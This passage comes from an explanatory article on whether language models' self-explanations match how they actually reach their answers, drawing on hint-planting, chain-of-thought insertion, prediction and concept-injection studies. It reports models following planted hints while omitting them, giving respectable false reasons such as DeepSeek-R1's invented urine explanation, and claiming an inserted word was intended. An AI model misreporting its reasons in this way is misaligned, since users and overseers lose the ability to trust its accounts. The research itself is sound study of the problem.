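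Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch exists because the model learns to add and learns to explain in different ways. Training adjusts its weights until its totals are correct, whatever method it uses to reach them. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, written by people who carried the 1. Nobody could have discovered the mismatch from the answer alone, because both methods give 95.

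The evidence for the last-digit route is good. The features for "6 plus 9" were also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. When the researchers replaced these features with those for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

In another example from the same study, the model's explanation of its answer was much more accurate. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and had the model name one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", and wrote that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before it answered, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, the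 most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. The diagnosis the model gave as its reason had therefore contributed to its answer.

A user who read both self-explanations would probably find them equally convincing. She could not tell that the medical one was closer to what had happened inside the model.

These examples cannot show how often self-explanations are accurate, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose to present successes. They also say their diagrams are simplified and capture a small fraction of what the model does. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a model can give the right answer and then describe a method it did not use.

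### Planting a hint

Tracing is slow and often fails, so most researchers use an easier test. They add a hint to a question, check whether the model gives the hinted answer, and read what it writes. Many models write a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem, before they answer. Only some services show users this text.

*Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that tested whether models mention the hints that affected their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a professor, and another to unauthorised access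 to the answer key.

A second paper by Young, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares the chain of thought with the visible answer by searching both for words related to the hint. It covers the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

| Where a hint-related word appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and visible answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
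| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

About a third of these cases had a sign of the hint in the visible answer, and 88% had one in either the answer or the chain of thought. The share of cases with a hint-related word only in the chain of thought ranged across models from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

The 55.4% figure includes many visible answers that gave no reason at all, so it is not the share of answers that gave a false reason. Young read just over 60 cases closely and found that the models with the highest shares mostly answered with a bare letter, such as "B", which leaves out the hint along with any other explanation.

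Some answers did give a false reason. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose between statements about diabetic patients. Its chain of thought supported the statement that they get more urinary infections, but the hint pointed to another, that mineral deposits are less likely to form on their catheters. The model chose the hinted statement. The reason in its visible answer was that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which contains fewer minerals to deposit. Young found no trace of this reason in the chain of thought. A patient who read the answer would have seen a plausible physiological explanation without learning that the model had followed a hint.

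Young hypothesizes that training may encourage such omissions. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, they do not train it to repeat in the visible answer the influences it mentioned in its chain of thought. He did not test this hypothesis.

Some cases may also not belong in the total. Young counts a case as influenced if the model gave the hinted answer, even though the model might have made the same mistake without the hint. His companion study covers almost the same cases and describes them as ones where the model changed its answer after seeing the hint. If that description is right, it removes most of the doubt.

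### Three ways to judge the same text

Word searches are a crude way to tell whether a text mentions a hint. When the hint concerned a previous answer, the search words included "consistent", so a chain of thought that called a result "consistent with Newton's second law" would have counted as mentioning the hint. The search would also have missed indirect mentions of the professor, such as a remark that the person asking seemed knowledgeable. Chance matches probably inflate the count more for chains of thought than for visible answers, because chains of thought are usually much longer.

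In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tried three methods on the same 10,276 cases from this experiment. Using 38 search patterns, Young found that 74.4% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also voted on the texts that matched no pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, the figure was 69.7%.

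The methods disagreed most on the cases involving the professor. The patterns and panel together found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of those cases, while Claude found one in 53.9%. A model might write in its chain of thought that a professor favours D, then work through the physics and arrive at D. It has mentioned the professor, but a reader could reasonably doubt that it gave his opinion as a reason.

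The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 when the patterns and panel judged the answers, and seventh when Claude did. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the patterns and panel and 74.8% with Claude. It had scored 39% in the earlier 2025 study, but that study also used different prompts and a different version of the model, so its figure is not directly comparable with the other two. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows how the researchers decided what to count.

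All three methods detected chains of thought that leave out a hint the model followed. A chain of thought is a better source than the visible answer, but the model produces both, and either can leave things out.

### Planting a reason

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tried to influence models' answers by inserting text into their chains of thought. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then began the chain of thought with a sentence ruling out Einstein and let the model continue. Some of these sentences included a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited Einstein's name, and others an extreme one, that he was human and the writer hated humans.

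Without the planted text, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time across 50 such lists. With an extreme reason planted in the chain of thought, the rate fell to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 8% for the two Qwen models. The chain of thought evidently helps to produce the answer, at least when it contains an instruction this direct.

The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out.

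| Model | Gave the planted reason when it was extreme | Gave it when it was mild |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave a more respectable reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. The letter to the applicant about her credit cards likewise gave an acceptable reason that had played no part in the decision.

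The results for mild reasons may look worse than they were. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing, but in another that they asked it after all 30,000 answers with a planted reason. If they asked it every time, some models had to explain omissions they had not made. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in only 56% of the mild cases, so its rate for actual omissions could be as high as 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

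That difference suggests that whether a model states its real reason depends partly on how acceptable that reason is. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, and this training may well affect what models write about their reasons. If so, self-explanations will be least reliable where the people affected most need them. For example, a lender's chatbot might readily mention a missed payment but hardly ever mention an applicant's ethnicity, even if both had affected the decision.

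### Explanations that help with prediction

Most of the evidence so far comes from situations that researchers designed to expose inaccurate explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested self-explanations in more ordinary conditions and got more favourable results. They tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer makes it easier to predict the model's next answer.

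The study used seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In a typical case, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether he had heart disease and explained its judgment. A predictor then read about a second patient who differed in one or two details, and predicted the model's judgment of him. It made one prediction with only the model's first answer and another with the explanation as well.

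A simple difference in accuracy would be unfair to models that are easy to predict anyway, because it leaves less room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations have reduced the total number of mistakes by 30%, counting any new ones they caused. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives a gain of 0.30. A gain of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions less accurate.

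The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% for the smallest model to about 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. Larger models tended to do better in model families with public sizes, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend.

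Some of the results behind these averages were bad. On moral dilemmas, the gain averaged only 6% across all models and was −30% for Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized model. Mayne and colleagues also counted "highly misleading" explanations, which led all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. These made up about 15% of the explanations from the smallest model and 6 to 9% of those from the larger commercial ones.

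In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal, it follows the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under the stated principle the car should have continued again, but the model chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the sex of the people made the difference, and the explanation had not mentioned it.

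An engineer who reads thousands of explanations can benefit from a 35% gain even if some of them are misleading, but a person who receives only one explanation doesn't benefit from the average and can't tell whether hers is misleading.

All five predictors were language models, and without an explanation they too often predicted that changing a detail would change the answer. This bias made explanations look more useful. Qwen3-32B made this error in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20% when it was given the explanation. The two strongest predictors made fewer such errors without explanations and improved by only about five percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. People may have different biases, so explanations could help them more or less.

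### Twenty-eight people try it

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the formula above. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

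The explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, and hurt when a vivid detail distracted the reader. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would also call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

This one small study tested an older model and used different questions from those Mayne and colleagues used, so it does not contradict their results. But it does give a reason for caution about using language models as predictors, because a language model and the human volunteers made the same prediction on the same questions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An explanation that helps a language model may therefore not help a loan applicant as much.

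The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about short passages, and another language model predicted their answers to further questions about the same passages. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while their chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24 points. A feature attribution, computed to show which sentence in the passage had most influenced the answer, raised it by 10 to 17 points, although it was much less fluent than the models' own explanations. On this evidence, anyone who can get a chain of thought or a feature attribution should prefer it to an explanation written afterwards.

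### Useful predictions from the wrong method

Someone who believed the schoolbook account of how the model adds 36 and 59 could usually predict its answers to other sums. They would expect it to answer 85 to 47 + 38, and would probably be right. But the account would mislead an engineer who wanted to repair the model's arithmetic, because she would look for a step that carries the 1 instead of a rough estimate and a memorised table of last digits.

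Mayne and colleagues call their measure a test of faithfulness, but an explanation can pass it just by correctly describing how the output depends on the input. The lender's sentence about the missed payment would pass for this reason.

For the refused applicant, that may be enough. The trolley case is troubling because the explanation failed even at this.

An explanation can also help without containing any information about the particular model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations produced gains of 28 to 33%, while the models' own produced 30 to 36%. Borrowed explanations therefore gave about nine tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the model being explained. This probably worked because models tend to judge such cases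 similarly, so an explanation of why one model predicts heart disease fits the others fairly well.

Chains of thought in the study by Hong and Roth showed a similar pattern. Those from Meta's Llama 3 raised the share of correct predictions by 24 points for its own answers and by 18 for other models' answers. A chain of thought might, for example, include the fact that the passage doesn't give the opening date of a certain office, which helps to predict the answers of any model that has read the passage.

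The remaining tenth comes from models' own explanations doing slightly better than borrowed ones, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across all five families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to how they decide. Another possibility is that the same weights that make a model treat cholesterol as important may also make it more likely to write that cholesterol is important. Its explanations would then fit its own answers better than another model's would, even if it had no information about how it had reached any particular answer.

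### Can a model report on its own states?

Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for privileged access more directly by putting a known state into a model and checking whether the model could report it. To get a pattern for "all capitals", for instance, he recorded the model's internal activity while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

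When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude Opus 4.1's network, the model replied that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it replied that it noticed nothing. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at a suitable point in the network and strength. Some other models did this too, but less often.

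Lindsey requires a report to meet four criteria before he counts it as introspective:

- It must be accurate. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 fails here.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. A model may correctly write that it is a transformer only because its training text said so.
- The dependence must run through the inside of the model. If a model has been writing about the sea for a page, it can conclude that the sea is on its mind by reading the page.
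- The model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it puts this into words. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it is likely to write "love", and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" merely because that has become the likeliest word.

The injection experiment gives good evidence for the first three. The model's reply was accurate and changed with the injection, and the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. He asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, so an impulse to write about shouting would not by itself produce the answer "yes". He admits he has not shown such a representation directly.

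A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the model has a general ability to examine itself. The injection might disturb the model's activity, something in the network might detect the disturbance, and the injected concept might then affect the choice of words. The report would still carry information about an internal state. Lindsey allows that the mechanisms may be shallow and narrowly specialised, and he warns that the rest of a reply may be invented. For example, he could not verify Opus 4.1's description of the injected thought as "overly intense".

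Models also miss injected concepts much more often than they detect them, so a model's failure to report a concept is weak evidence that none was injected. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of their trials, and the model detects a fifth of the injections and never raises a false alarm. It then reports nothing in 90% of all trials (40% with an injection and 50% without), so there is still a 44% chance that a concept was present when it reports nothing.

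In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to write that. The model replied that the word was an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the inserted word. This time the model replied that it had intended the word.

This bears on Sarkar's argument that a second answer cannot report on the first if it has no access to what produced the first. The model's second answer did depend on its earlier internal activity, so it had some access. But its statement that it had intended the word was false, since Lindsey had chosen and inserted the word. A self-explanation can therefore depend on a model's internal states and still be wrong about what produced an output.

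Explaining a decision takes much more than detecting an injected concept. The applicant would want to know how much each of her details affected the result. To tell her, a model would have to report how its answer depended on its input, and these experiments did not test whether it can. Concept injection is also unlike anything that happens in normal use. Lindsey found that the most capable models he tested did best, so later models may do better, but a 20% success rate under favourable conditions gives a user little to rely on.

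### People misreport their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a test in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered when asked about it.

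Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their choices, they often have no access to the process behind them and rely on common ideas about why people choose things. An observer who shares those ideas can give much the same explanation. The borrowed explanations are consistent with this argument, since they worked nearly as well as models' own. So is the model's schoolbook account of addition, which it could have given for anyone's sum.

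The comparison suggests how to check models' self-explanations, though it does not make them more reliable. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by comparing many shoppers' choices, and the shoppers' reasons would never have revealed it. Suppose the tenant tells a chatbot that her landlord is a lawyer and thinks he may keep her deposit, and the chatbot agrees with him. If she asks whether his being a lawyer affected the answer, she will learn little from the reply. She would do better to start several new conversations, leave him out of half of them, and compare the answers.
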